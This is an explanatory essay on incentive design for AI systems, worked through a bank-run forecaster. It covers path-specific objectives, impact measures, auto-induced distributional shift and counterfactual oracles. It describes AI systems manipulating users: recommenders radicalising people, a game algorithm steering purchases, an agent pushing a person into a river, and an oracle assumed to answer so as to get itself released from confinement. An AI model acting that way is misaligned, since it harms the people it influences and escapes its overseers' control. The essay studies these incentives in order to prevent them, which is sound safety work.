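Someone has to decide which paths to switch off. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, answer with the notion of *delicate state*, a part of the world that is both *subtle*, meaning that it is hard to specify a reward for it, and *manipulable*, meaning that deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. They give five reasons why a state can be hard to reward:

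- There may be no defensible ranking of its values, or it may be wrong to write one down. Farquhar and colleagues mention people's beliefs, preferences and political views.
- A ranking may exist, but nobody trusts the designers to describe it correctly.
- The designers may be unable to enforce the reward. If the state is the machinery that computes the reward, a system that alters the machinery may also remove the penalty for altering it.
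- The law may forbid the reward. Deliberately moving the market price of an asset may be market manipulation, whichever way the price goes.
- The designers may want to keep roles separate, much as judges may have to apply the law as it stands and ignore the political consequences.

Depositors' confidence in a bank plausibly qualifies for several reasons. It is vague, people disagree about how much confidence a shaky bank deserves, and in some places deliberately changing it would be a crime. Leaving such a state out of the reward is not enough, because the bank's scoring rule already omits it and still rewards frightening depositors.

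Removing the incentive to influence the delicate state makes a system safe only if that state is also *stable*, meaning that influence not aimed at it is unlikely to harm it.

### The objective, and why it simplifies

Farquhar and colleagues consider sequential decisions in a world with a robust part S, which designers are happy for the system to influence, and a delicate part Z. At each step the system observes both parts, acts, and receives a reward. The next values of S and Z depend on their current values and on the action.

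Their definition takes a SCIM $\mathcal{M}$ with graph G and needs three further choices: a subgraph G′ containing the arrows that count, a policy π that the system will follow at later steps, and a *default action* $\bar a$. The PSO for an action a is

$$\mathcal{U}^{G',\bar a}_{\pi,a}(\epsilon) = SE_{G'}(a, \bar a;\, \mathcal{U}, \epsilon)_{\mathcal{M}_{\pi,\bar a}}.$$

SE is Pearl's path-specific effect, $\mathcal{U}$ is the total reward and ε stands for the exogenous variables. The PSO is the extra reward that a brings compared with $\bar a$ when the choice between them affects the reward only through the arrows in G′.

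Farquhar and colleagues then prove in four steps that, for the right G′, this is the same as ordinary reward with the delicate state held at its default value.

1. Remove from the graph every later arrow into Z that comes from an action or from the robust state. Both kinds have to go. If a newspaper reports the forecast and depositors read the newspaper, cutting only the direct arrow from forecast to depositors would leave a detour.
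2. No path now leads from the action to Z, so Z takes the values it would have had under the default action, whatever the system does. Write these as $\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a}$.
3. Everything else responds to the real action as usual, with $\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a}$ as an input. The total reward in the modified model is therefore the nested response $\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a},a}$.
4. The path-specific effect subtracts the reward under $\bar a$. This term is the same for every candidate action, so it cannot affect which one is best.

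Hence, up to that constant,

$$\mathcal{U}^{G',\bar a}_{\pi,a}(\epsilon) = \mathcal{U}_{\pi,\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a},a}(\epsilon).$$

A system that is optimal for the PSO is optimal for ordinary reward in the modified graph G′. G′ has no path from the action to Z, so by the path test there is no instrumental control incentive on Z. The real world still has such a path, so the result depends on training the system on the modified score.

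A path-specific objective (PSO) differs from an *impact measure*, which penalises a system for changing some part of the world, such as the delicate state. According to the tutorial by Carey and colleagues, a system with an impact measure tries to avoid causing change, while a system with a PSO simply doesn't try to cause it. For the bank, a heavy enough penalty on influencing depositors would make silence the best output, because even "calm" alters what they do on draw 4. Under a PSO with silence as the default, the system still forecasts "calm".

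### The default decides the forecast

For the bank, the whole calculation comes down to asking what the depositors would do after the default output and scoring each forecast against that. Each default therefore selects one column of the earlier table of scores, and with it a best forecast:

| Default output | Score of "run" | Score of "calm" | What the system forecasts | Chance of a run once depositors read it |
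|---|---|---|---|---|
| silence | 0.4 | 0.6 | "calm" | 0.3 |
| "calm" | 0.3 | 0.7 | "calm" | 0.3 |
| "run" | 0.9 | 0.1 | "run" | 0.9 |

Silence always scores 0. With the default "run", the objective scores the forecast against depositors who are already panicking, so "run" is the best output. The system publishes it, and real depositors read it and panic. The designers wanted to avoid this, yet the third objective satisfies the theorem as fully as the other two. The harm comes from the choice of default, not from an incentive to influence depositors, since the system's score would be the same if they never heard the forecast.

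More generally, the system forecasts "run" whenever the default makes a run more likely than not. Even silence can be such a default, because its effect depends on what people expect. If the bank's forecaster has published a forecast every Monday for years, a Monday without one may alarm people. Suppose that silence would lead to a run with probability 0.6. The system would then forecast "run", which would score 0.6 against 0.4 for "calm", and publishing that forecast would raise the real chance of a run to 0.9.

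### Barging, and two signalling games

Farquhar and colleagues test the objective in a simulated world where an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path takes so much time that the agent gets at most a small reward. A person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push them into a river. The person's position is the delicate state.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
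|---|---|---|
| take the long path | reward 1, episode ends | reward 1, episode ends |
| take the short path | nothing happens | reward 10, episode ends |
| barge | person falls in the river, reward 0 | nothing happens |

The standard agent barges and then takes the short path, for a total reward of 10. The path-specific agent evaluates its actions with the person's position held at "on the path". Under that assumption the short path is never worth taking, however much the agent barges, so it takes the long path for a reward of 1.

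Farquhar and colleagues ran the path-specific agent with a 10% chance of a random action at each step, so it occasionally barges by accident. The person is then in the river at the next decision. That state becomes the objective's new starting point, so the agent takes the short path and collects 10. To compare the agents, Farquhar and colleagues added an "oracle" return, which includes a barging penalty of 11 that the agents never receive in training.

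| Agent | Average reward | Average reward with the barging penalty |
|---|---|---|
| standard | 10 | −1 |
| path-specific | 1 | 1 |
| path-specific, 10% random actions | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The randomised agent earns more ordinary reward than the careful one, but only because of its accidents. It still doesn't barge on purpose, because the objective evaluates barging as if the person were still on the path. A training method that passed the later reward of 10 back to the barging move would teach the agent to barge on purpose, so each action's credit has to be calculated separately.

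Farquhar and colleagues admit that simply penalising the agent for barging would have worked in this world. They intend the method for states where nobody can write such a penalty. The experiment has two states, three actions and known dynamics, so it shows how the definition behaves but gives no evidence that anyone can apply it at scale. Their other experiment simulates a recommender whose users' tastes drift even when the recommender has no incentive to change them.

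Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, tested the method on two games in which one player sends a signal to another. In the first, a defender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and chooses whether to defend or retreat. An attacker sees that choice but not the defender's strength, and wants to attack only a weak defender. The defender earns 2 for escaping attack and 1 for acting according to its type, which means defending if strong and retreating if weak. A weak defender does better by bluffing, because it earns 2 if it defends, but is attacked and earns only 1 if it retreats. When Sahbane and colleagues cut the path from the defender's move to the attacker's, the defender's move affected only the 1 for acting according to type, and the trained defender became honest.

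In the second game, the sender earns something only if the receiver's bet comes out the way the sender wants. Usually that means a correct bet, but one time in ten the sender does better if the receiver is misled. Cutting the path through the bet removes the motive to mislead, but it also makes all policies score the same, so the sender learns nothing. The same would happen to a bank system that scored 1 whenever no run occurred. It can help only by reassuring depositors, so with that path cut, all three outputs score 0.6.

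Sahbane and colleagues say that a sender trained this way won't persuade, teach or coordinate with the receiver either. Their alternative, *shielding*, checks each improved policy for deception and keeps the last one that passed. It found the best honest policy in both games. But it needs a safe starting policy, and their check covers every possible state of the game, which they warn may become intractable in larger problems.

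### What experiments cannot show

The diagram specifies which path to cut, but calculating the objective also requires knowing what would have happened without the action's influence along that path. *The Veto Variable* (2026), on the incentives of an AI system that a human can overrule, says that path-specific objectives remove unwanted control incentives, but treats the causal test as "diagnostic vocabulary". The test classifies a channel, and one still has to establish separately whether the channel is open and whether the system would benefit from using it.

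The one-week bank forecast requires only knowing how often runs follow silence. The problem becomes harder when the action changes something it is permitted to change, which then changes the delicate state.

Suppose depositors ignore the forecast and look only at the bank's cash. On Monday the system forecasts whether the bank will fail by Friday, and "run" now means that it will. The forecast affects the bank's cash on Tuesday, because a warning leads some banks to raise money and scares lenders away from others. Depositors withdraw if the bank is short of cash, and the bank fails if it is short and they withdraw. Suppose 60% of banks are short after either silence or "run", and "calm" has no effect on cash. Depositors are the delicate state and silence is the default.

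To score "run", the objective has to use the cash that the bank would have after "run", since the effect of cash on the bank's survival counts. But the depositors have to respond to the cash that it would have after silence, since effects through them don't count. So in the scored version of events, the bank fails only if it would be short of cash under both outputs. Experiments can show that 60% of banks are short after "run" and 60% after silence, but not how far the two groups overlap, because no bank receives both outputs in the same week. The overlap could be anything from 20% to 60% of banks, which puts the score of "run" between 0.2 and 0.6. Since "calm" scores 0.4, no experiment can determine which forecast the objective favours.

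Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, call a variable like the cash a *recanting witness* because it behaves as if the action had been "run" on one path and silence on another. A recanting witness is a variable that the action reaches by an active path, and that has both an active path and a switched-off path to the outcome. The paper proves that if the graph contains one, the path-specific effect cannot be computed even from the results of every possible experiment. If the graph contains none and the exogenous variables are independent, the effect can be computed from experiments.

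The proof uses two models that predict the same results for every experiment. Each has a variable that is 1 in two thirds of cases under a first setting and in one third under a second. When the setting changes from the first to the second, the variable goes from 0 to 1 in a third of cases in one model and in no cases in the other.

They illustrate the criterion with the AIDS drug AZT. In their diagram, AZT can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and headaches, which patients treat with painkillers. Pneumonia affects survival both directly and through the antibiotics, so it is a recanting witness if we try to remove only the effect through antibiotics. Headaches affect survival only through painkillers, so the corresponding question about painkillers has an answer.

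In the sequential model of Farquhar and colleagues, the robust state at the next step is a witness because it affects both the reward directly and the later delicate state. They conclude that path-specific effects more than one time step ahead cannot be identified from experiments. (Their restatement of the theorem contains a stray "no" that reverses its meaning; the version in Avin and colleagues is correct.) *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) examines a standard medical set-up with four paths and finds that the effects along two of them remain unidentifiable without stronger assumptions. Recanting-twin effects are a substitute that replaces the witness with a fresh draw from its distribution.

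One can also assume that being short after "run" is independent of being short after silence. The overlap is then 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and "calm" wins narrowly, but this forecast depends on the assumption.

A simulator is another way to get a definite answer, because a programmer can replay the same random numbers. The program runs once with the default action and records the delicate state at each step. It then runs again with the same random numbers and the action under evaluation, overwrites the delicate state with the recorded values, and adds up the rewards. This computes the objective exactly, but only for the simulated world. Two simulators could match every statistic from real banks and still differ in the overlap, so the answer depends partly on how the programmer wrote the simulator.

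### Three ways to fill in the delicate state

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three practical ways to estimate the delicate state n steps ahead. In the table, $\bar z$ is the estimate, and $s_t$ and $z_t$ are the current states.

| Estimate | Value used | What the designer needs | Depositors in the bank example |
|---|---|---|---|
| policy baseline | $\bar z \sim p_{\bar\pi}(Z_{t+n} \mid s_t, z_t)$, the outcome of a trusted policy $\bar\pi$ | a good simulation of the whole system | behave as they would after silence |
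| state baseline | $\bar z \sim \hat p(z_{t+n} \mid z_t, s_t)$, the prediction of a chosen rule | knowledge of how the state usually evolves | withdraw at their usual rate |
| fixed state | $\bar z = z_t$ | a record of the current state | keep doing what they are doing today |

Farquhar and colleagues consider the policy baseline the most principled and regard the other two as heuristics. All three remove the control incentive even if the estimate is wrong, provided that $\bar z$ doesn't depend on anything downstream of the action. A poor estimate makes the system's decisions worse but doesn't give it a reason to influence the delicate state. Farquhar and colleagues add that $\bar z$ should not depend on the policy in training either, because otherwise the usual guarantees that training will converge no longer apply. Taylor's rule breaks this second condition because it uses the system's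 own behaviour as the default. Setting $\bar z$ to the actual consequences of the system's own policy gives the ordinary objective, including its control incentive.

The fixed state is the easiest baseline to implement, but Farquhar and colleagues recommend it only where the state should change little. It would not work for the bank forecaster. If depositors are not withdrawing en masse on Monday, the answer is scored as if they won't all week, so "calm" scores 1 and "run" scores 0 even when the accounts show that the bank is doomed. A system that predicts changes in the delicate state needs a baseline in which that state can change.

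Using a fixed state can cause a subtler problem when that state is a person's preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses an objective that scores every future step by the person's initial preferences, which amounts to a fixed-state estimate with preferences as the delicate state. In the paper's example, a system can expose a man named Bob to conspiracy theories. In his natural state, he rates this exposure at −100. Once influenced, he rates it at 100, but he returns to his natural state if the system stops. Scoring each step by Bob's preferences at that moment rewards the system for converting him, since every exposure after the first step earns 100. Scoring by his initial preferences prevents this if he starts in his natural state. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system first meets him, the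 best policy under this objective is to keep exposing him to conspiracy theories, although he would lose interest if left alone. The paper calls this *reward lock-in*.

"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight ways of scoring a system when preferences can change. Each either allows influence that seems undesirable or is so cautious that, in many settings, the only optimal behaviour is to do nothing.

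## Influence that remains when the incentive is gone

Under a path-specific objective, depositors still react to the forecast. With the original numbers this was harmless, because the system forecast "calm" and the chance of a run fell from 0.4 to 0.3. A small change to the bank gives a worse result.

### The same objective at a weaker bank

Suppose the bank is in slightly worse shape, so that the probability of a run is 0.55 if the system publishes nothing. Depositors react to forecasts as before, running with probability 0.9 after "run" and 0.3 after "calm". With silence as the default, "run" scores 0.55 and "calm" scores 0.45. The system therefore publishes "run", which raises the probability of a run to 0.9.

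The forecast would still score 0.55 if the depositors never heard it, so there is no instrumental control incentive (ICI) on them. The default doesn't cause the damage either, unlike in the case where an unexpected silence alarmed people. The bank really was more likely than not to have a run, so an honest observer with no stake in the outcome would have made the same forecast, and publishing it would have done the same damage.

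The two forecasts differ by only 0.1 in score, but by 0.6 in the chance of a run once depositors have read them. The system chooses by score, and the large effect comes along with the choice. To see how this adds up, take 100 banks, half of them like the original and half like the weaker one:

| Policy | Expected runs at 50 original banks | Expected runs at 50 weaker banks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
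| always silent | 20 | 27.5 | 47.5 |
| maximise the ordinary score | 45 | 45 | 90 |
| path-specific objective, default silence | 15 | 45 | 60 |
| always "calm" | 15 | 15 | 30 |

Removing the incentive avoids a third of the runs that the ordinary score-maximiser would bring about. But the path-specific system still causes more runs than silence would. (Whether depositors at a weak bank ought to hear "calm" is a separate matter.)

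### Stability

Farquhar and colleagues rely on the delicate state being stable, meaning that it is hard to harm by accident, though perhaps easy to harm on purpose. They compare it to a puzzle box, which comes apart easily under the right pressure in the right places but survives random fumbling, or even use as a mallet. They also draw an analogy to computer security. Making users type out a phrase before a website deletes their files makes accidental deletion rare, but an intruder can type the phrase too. Requiring a password would guard against both accidents and intruders. Path-specific objectives suit states that are safe against accidents but not against deliberate attack.

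One counterexample refutes stability. Depositors' confidence in the weaker bank was not stable, since an ordinary forecast with no motive behind it started a run. Proving stability is much harder. If a state is manipulable, some sequence of actions harms it, and a system could in principle produce that sequence without aiming at anything. So no manipulable state is stable under every behaviour, and any claim of stability has to specify a range of behaviours. The evidence for such a claim is that people looked for harm within that range and didn't find it. Farquhar and colleagues call proof of stability "contingent, empirical, and a matter of degree".

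"Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives" suggests that stability is a reasonable assumption for parts of the world that designers can isolate, such as the program that computes a reward, and for parts that already withstand competing pressures, such as political views. Most people hear arguments from many directions and can think critically about them. That argument seems weaker for a system that supplies much of what somebody reads, because that person then meets fewer competing pressures. It also has little bearing on the behaviour that training will select, which is not random.

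### A recommender that changes its own users

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) named the general phenomenon in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. A *distributional shift* is a change over time in the data that a learning system receives, and it is *auto-induced* if the system's own behaviour causes it. Snow on the roads is an ordinary shift for a crash predictor trained on summer data, while a news recommender causes an auto-induced shift if its inflammatory articles drive moderate readers away. Auto-induced shifts can be good, as when a collision alert makes drivers brake and so prevents the crash it predicted.

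Krueger and colleagues also distinguish between incentives that are *present* and incentives that are *revealed*. An incentive is present if some behaviour would improve performance, and revealed if the learner would tend to learn that behaviour given enough capacity and training. An incentive that is present but not revealed is *hidden*. A recommender that learns only from whether it predicted the latest click is not rewarded for making users more predictable next month, so its incentive to do so may stay hidden.

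They then show that changing the training procedure can reveal it, even when the performance measure stays the same. Their example is *population-based training*, which trains many learners in parallel and at regular intervals replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In one test, a learner predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero, so the best prediction is zero for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes exactly zero in the next round, which makes it easier to predict. Ordinary training settled on the accurate predictions. With population-based training and a large population, learners often predicted more than 0.5, which made their current predictions less accurate but the next round easier.

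Krueger and colleagues propose *context swapping* as a remedy. Each learner moves between parallel copies of the environment, so if it makes one copy easier to predict, the next learner there benefits. In the simple tests, this reduced the bad behaviour to nearly its level under ordinary training, except in some runs with small populations and very frequent selection.

Krueger and colleagues' simulated recommender is closer to a real application. At each step a user arrives, the system chooses a type of article to show most prominently, and the user clicks on something. In the simulation, users become more interested in whatever type of article they see, and users who like what they see return more often. Population-based training improved accuracy faster, but it also shifted users' interests faster and further. The user base usually collapsed to a single type of user within a few hundred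 steps. Among recommenders of equal accuracy, population-based training caused more shift than ordinary training only above about 60% accuracy. Context swapping did not work well here.

Farquhar and colleagues used this simulation to test path-specific objectives. They had 10 types of user, 10 types of article and 20 parallel environments, and ran 2,000 steps with selection every 10. They treated users' interests as the delicate state, but not users' loyalty to the service, on the view that a recommender may fairly win loyalty by serving people well. The path-specific objective changed only the score that decided which recommenders to copy. The score came from simulated interests instead of the users' actual interests, in one of three versions:

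- The fixed-state version used the interests that users had at the start.
- The policy baseline used the interests that users would have developed if a recommender had shown them articles at random.
- The state baseline assumed that each user's favourite type of article became slightly more of a favourite at every step.

On average over 100 runs, all three versions reduced the drift in users' interests compared with no intervention. The policy baseline did slightly better than the other two. None reduced accuracy meaningfully or added more than 15% to the training time. Loyalty drifted as much as before, as Farquhar and colleagues intended. Their choice of delicate state left in place the incentive to lose users who are hard to predict, an incentive that Krueger and colleagues had counted among the problems.

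But interests still drifted under every version, even under a recommender that chose articles at random and so had no objective and therefore no incentive. Accurate recommenders also caused drift by repeatedly showing each user the same few topics, because repetition strengthens an interest in this simulation.

That also explains why context swapping reduced the drift in interests at first but increased it by the end. Swapping slowed early learning, but it also acted as a regulariser, a constraint that keeps a learner from fitting its data too closely, and this eventually made the recommenders more accurate. Farquhar and colleagues add that context swapping only weakens the control incentive, because each learner returns to the same environments after a fixed number of steps. The environments also diverge during training, so they stop being good stand-ins for what would have happened without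 the learner's influence.

This was an early, small simulation, and the drift under random recommendations follows from its assumption that people always come to like what they see, so it cannot show how far real tastes move. But it does show that drift in a working system can have several sources, and that a path-specific objective removes only one of them. Farquhar and colleagues offered a corrected score for the agent that pushed a person into a river, but they could not do so for this experiment because they did not know what a desirable change in someone's preferences would be.

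### When the best action is also the harmful one

Side effects matter most when they consistently push in the same direction. Farquhar and colleagues describe a user whose present outlook makes them most interested in content that would radicalise them. Carey gives a similar case, in which users prefer to click on persuasive videos even before any video has persuaded them. A recommender with no incentive to change anyone's mind would then still show radicalising content to the people it would radicalise.

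This example adds numbers to one from the discussion under a post on this subject. A recommender suggests up to five posts, one at a time, and the user leaves at the first one they don't click. Users click each cat post with probability 0.5. They click the first panda post with probability 0.4, but reading it makes them so fond of pandas that they click every later panda post.

| Chance of clicking a first panda post | Expected clicks, all cats | Expected clicks, all pandas | Expected clicks, all pandas, if opinions stayed as they were |
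|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.97 | 2.00 | 0.66 |
| 0.55 | 0.97 | 2.75 | 1.16 |

An ordinary click-maximiser shows pandas in both rows. A recommender scored on users' original opinions compares the second and fourth columns, so it shows cats in the top row and pandas in the bottom row. In the bottom row, every user who clicks on the first panda develops a new passion.

The post itself, Armstrong and Gorman (2021), *Counterfactual control incentives*, raises a more serious problem about how a system learns to predict. It criticizes the repair that Carey and colleagues proposed for the recommender, which was to predict clicks from the user's original opinions. Armstrong and Gorman apply the repair to a mobile game in which an algorithm picks a new player's first opponent and earns whatever the player then spends on weapons. The algorithm can manipulate the player by choosing a skilled opponent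 with an expensive weapon, so that the player loses, attributes the loss to the weapon, and buys it. The repair is meant to protect the player's ranking of the weapons, so the repaired algorithm predicts purchases as if that ranking had not changed.

Suppose the choice is between a plain longsword and an expensive, gaudy sword that is no better, and the player starts out knowing this. Losing to an opponent with either sword teaches the player that swords are useful. The two matches differ only in how they affect the player's ranking of the two swords. When the algorithm restores the original ranking, it predicts that the player will buy the cheaper longsword in both cases, so the repair removes its incentive to pick the opponent with the gaudy sword.

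Suppose the gaudy sword were instead an expensive mace, again no better than the longsword. Watching a mace in action teaches the player how to use one, as well as making it seem stronger.

| Opponent's weapon | Skill the player learns | Player's ranking | What the player buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| longsword | sword | unchanged | longsword |
| mace | mace | favours the mace | mace |
| mace | mace | unchanged | never observed |

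To score the mace match, the repaired algorithm needs the case in the last row, which never happens. Its records fit two theories equally well: that players buy what they rank highest, or that they buy what they know how to use. Under the ranking theory, the algorithm predicts a longsword purchase and the repair works. Under the skill theory, it predicts a mace purchase whatever the ranking, so it keeps promoting the mace as it would without the repair.

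More data may not help much, because any players who learn the mace without changing their ranking are probably unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who ignores how strong the weapons are and buys the mace because it looks good. The algorithm would then plan every newcomer's first match around this one artist's tastes.

A researcher on the 2021 paper by Everitt and colleagues replied that a variable can still be subject to side effects when there is no control incentive on it, and that they had added the word "instrumental" to the name for this reason. Armstrong answered that the problem was worse than side effects, since the system can learn to behave as though it were manipulating the variable on purpose. He seems right about the mace algorithm. The panda recommender in the bottom row of the table predicts correctly and changes opinions only incidentally, but the mace algorithm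 gets credit for the effect of the changed ranking because its prediction attributes that effect to skill. The diagram cuts the path through the ranking, but the learned predictor still includes its effect through a neighbouring variable.

Another reply in the same discussion suggests protecting the player's skill as well as the ranking. The same can be done for any other variable that carries the influence, but each addition leaves the algorithm less able to choose sensibly. If that loss is acceptable, the reply points out, choosing opponents at random would be simpler.

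### Impact incentives

An ICI test finds nothing wrong with the forecast "run" at the weaker bank, but the *impact incentive* that Carey defines does catch it. The definition comes from *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact*, the revised form of the 2020 paper by Carey and colleagues. It compares the system's behaviour with a baseline policy π′ and needs a distance δ between values of the variable W. There is an impact incentive on W, above a threshold c, if every optimal policy π gives

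$$E[\delta(W_\pi, W_{\pi'})] > c.$$

In the bank example, the baseline is silence, and the distance is 1 if depositors behave differently from how they would have after silence, and 0 otherwise. As in the original example, we assume that depositors who would run after silence would also run after the forecast "run", and that those who would run after "calm" would also run after silence. The expected distance is then the difference between the probabilities of a run with and without the forecast. At the weaker bank, the path-specific system forecasts "run", which changes what depositors do with probability 0.9 − 0.55 = 0.35. So there is an impact incentive for any threshold below 0.35, but no ICI. At the original bank, the system forecasts "calm", and the expected distance is 0.1.

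Here, an "incentive" to move a variable means only that whoever maximises the score will also move that variable. It doesn't imply that the movement is helpful or harmful. At the original bank, the impact was to prevent a run.

A diagram admits an impact incentive on W exactly when the decision can affect both W and the score, even if by separate paths. Carey proves both directions. If the decision cannot affect W, then W is the same under every policy and its distance from the baseline is zero. If the decision cannot affect the score, then every policy is optimal, including the baseline, which is at distance zero from itself. For the other direction, let every variable on the paths to W and to the score copy the decision, which can be 0 or 1. The optimal policy chooses 1, so W differs from its value under a baseline of 0.

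Any forecast that people read and designers score meets this condition. The diagram could rule out an instrumental control incentive, but it can almost never rule out side effects, so someone has to measure how large they are.

### Penalising change

An *impact measure* acts on that size directly. It subtracts a penalty from the score in proportion to the distance from the baseline:

$$U - \lambda\,\delta(W_\pi, W_{\pi'}).$$

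The weight λ sets how much score the system should give up to avoid a unit of change. Applied to the ordinary score for the two banks, with silence as the baseline, the penalty gives these results:

| Bank | "run" is best if λ is | "calm" is best if λ is | silence is best if λ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| original (0.4 after silence) | below 0.5 | 0.5 to 7 | above 7 |
| weaker (0.55 after silence) | below 2 | 2 to 2.8 | above 2.8 |

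Deterring "run" at the weaker bank takes a heavier penalty, because more depositors there would have run anyway and the forecast changes less. Only a weight between 2 and 2.8 produces "calm" at both banks, and a designer could not find that range without knowing how depositors react. With a weight above 7, the system gives no forecast at either bank, because the penalty also applies to changes that prevent runs. The expected number of runs in the hundred banks is then 47.5, compared with 30 if the system always forecasts "calm".

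Carey also points out that a penalty creates an ICI on the delicate variable, even where none existed before, because it makes the score depend on that variable. A path-specific recommender has no incentive to influence what users believe. Adding a penalty for every change in those beliefs gives it an incentive to steer them back towards the baseline. Designers sometimes want this. Carey's example is a platform on which politically motivated creators are pulling users towards extremism. Removing the recommender's incentive would not stop the creators, whereas an impact measure would give the recommender an incentive to suppress their content.

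The same behaviour would be objectionable if the users had good reasons to change their minds. Krueger and colleagues point out in a footnote that having no incentive to change someone's preferences is different from having an incentive to preserve them, and is often better, because people also change in response to good arguments and evidence. Depositors who learn that their bank is insolvent should become less confident. If the baseline were their confidence at the start of the week, an impact measure would reward the system for keeping them confident. If the baseline were instead how confident they would be if the system said nothing, this fault would disappear, because the bad news would reach them either way. But the system would still be penalised for telling them any truth they would have learned only from its forecast.

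In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2021) penalise shifts in people's tastes. Farquhar and colleagues group their method with others that avoid changing part of the environment for whatever reason, but also credit it with progress in modelling preferences. According to Carey, the paper shows that under certain assumptions one can infer what users would have clicked on with their original opinions. The inference treats opinion as a hidden variable and estimates it from gradual shifts in behaviour over long sequences of clicks. This would help both approaches, because a path-specific objective needs those hypothetical clicks and a penalty needs a baseline for measuring the shift. The inference doesn't determine which shifts deserve a penalty.

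Impact measures do have one practical advantage, which is that they can be adapted to use data from ordinary experiments. The distance defined above compares two outcomes that no experiment can observe together. Carey notes that a designer can instead compare the probability distributions of the two outcomes, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. Estimating these distributions only requires knowing how often each outcome follows each output.

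The drawback is that the divergence misses some influence. In the earlier variant of the bank example, silence and "calm" led to runs equally often but on different draws. The divergence there is zero, so the system incurs no penalty based on it, even though forecasting "calm" changes the outcome in eight weeks out of ten.

Carey advises using a path-specific objective when the worry is deliberate manipulation, and an impact measure when designers can say clearly how the variable should behave and want to prevent any departure from it. The weaker bank fits neither case well, because nobody is manipulating the depositors and nobody wants to hold the chance of a run at 0.55. A designer can get the system to forecast "calm" there by making "calm" the default or by tuning λ to the right range. Either way, the designer has built in the judgement that fewer runs are better, even though depositors'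 confidence was treated as delicate because nobody could be trusted to rank its values.

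## Answers scored as if nobody had read them

A path-specific objective needs an estimate of what depositors would have done without the forecast. The designers can get one by occasionally withholding the forecast and observing what depositors do. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, used this idea in a design for *oracles*, AI systems that can only answer questions. They assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that it earns the most reward by escaping its confinement, and that at least one possible answer would lead people to release it. Under these assumptions, an oracle that can collect reward after people read its answer will give one that gets it released.

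### Hiding the answer

Their *counterfactual oracle* works as follows.

1. A user asks about some measurable quantity F, such as a share price in three months, and the oracle produces an answer o.
2. A random draw decides whether to hide the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an *erasure*, and it has a small probability.
3. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of 0 and shuts down. Only then does anybody read the answer.
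4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits until F is known and rewards the oracle for how close o came.

With E for the erasure, and $I_E$ equal to 1 if it happens and 0 otherwise, the reward is

$$R = I_E\, S(F, o).$$

S is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that a forecaster does best on average by reporting the expected value of F. One example is $-(F-o)^2$. The expected reward is $P(E)\cdot E[S(F,o) \mid E]$, and the oracle cannot change $P(E)$. After an erasure nobody reads the answer, so F doesn't depend on it. The best answer is therefore $E[F \mid E]$, the expected value of F given an erasure.

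Suppose the bank's designers hide one forecast in a hundred and score only the hidden ones, and depositors react to a hidden forecast as they do to silence. The forecast "run" then earns 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.004 on average, while "calm" earns 0.006, so the system forecasts "calm". A path-specific objective with silence as its default action gives the same ranking, but hiding forecasts lets the designers observe what depositors do without a forecast instead of having to calculate it.

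The draw has to come after the answer, because an oracle that knew people would read its answer would get a reward of 0 whatever it said, and would have no reason to say anything useful. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's argument that if the learner can't predict the draw, it can't tell the cases that train it from the cases that people rely on, so good behaviour in one carries over to the other. The oracle must also be unable to influence the draw. Under the rule $-(F-o)^2$, a scored answer gets a reward of at most 0, so the oracle would otherwise prefer to have its answers read.

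### The diagram

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the counterfactual oracle as a *twin network*, a graph with two versions of the world. People read the answer in the actual world, while the score comes from a counterfactual world in which nobody does:

- answer → actual world
- answer → score
- counterfactual world → score

No arrow leads from the answer to the counterfactual world or from the actual world to the score, so no path runs from the answer through any reader to the score. The path test therefore rules out an instrumental control incentive (ICI) on anything readers do.

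A diagram of the training procedure itself looks less reassuring. It needs a node for what the public sees, which is either the forecast or a blank:

forecast → what the public sees → depositors → outcome → score

Each of these arrows has an effect in some weeks, so the path test allows an ICI on the depositors. But the whole path is never open in the same week:

| | Does the forecast affect depositors? | Does the outcome affect the score? |
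|---|---|---|
| people read the forecast | yes | no, the score is always 0 |
| nobody sees the forecast | no, depositors see a blank | yes |

The incentive is zero because a single draw controls both links. The arrows alone don't show this, so an auditor has to check how the procedure uses the draw.

### Stable forecasts

Most forecasters publish all their forecasts and learn from the outcomes. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts. In their example, a bank predicts that a loan applicant is likely to default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

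They write θ for a predictive model, D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using it, and ℓ for its loss, a measure of error. A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest expected loss on the data it brings about, compared with what every other model would lose on the data *that* model would bring about. A model is *performatively stable* if no other model would do better on the data it has itself brought about:

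$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; E_{Z \sim D(\theta_{PS})}\,\ell(Z;\theta).$$

The bank has two stable forecasts:

| Published output | Chance of a run | "run" would score | "calm" would score | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "run" | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | yes |
| "calm" | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | yes |
| silence | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | no |

Accuracy prefers "run", which scores 0.9 in the world it produces, against 0.7 for "calm".

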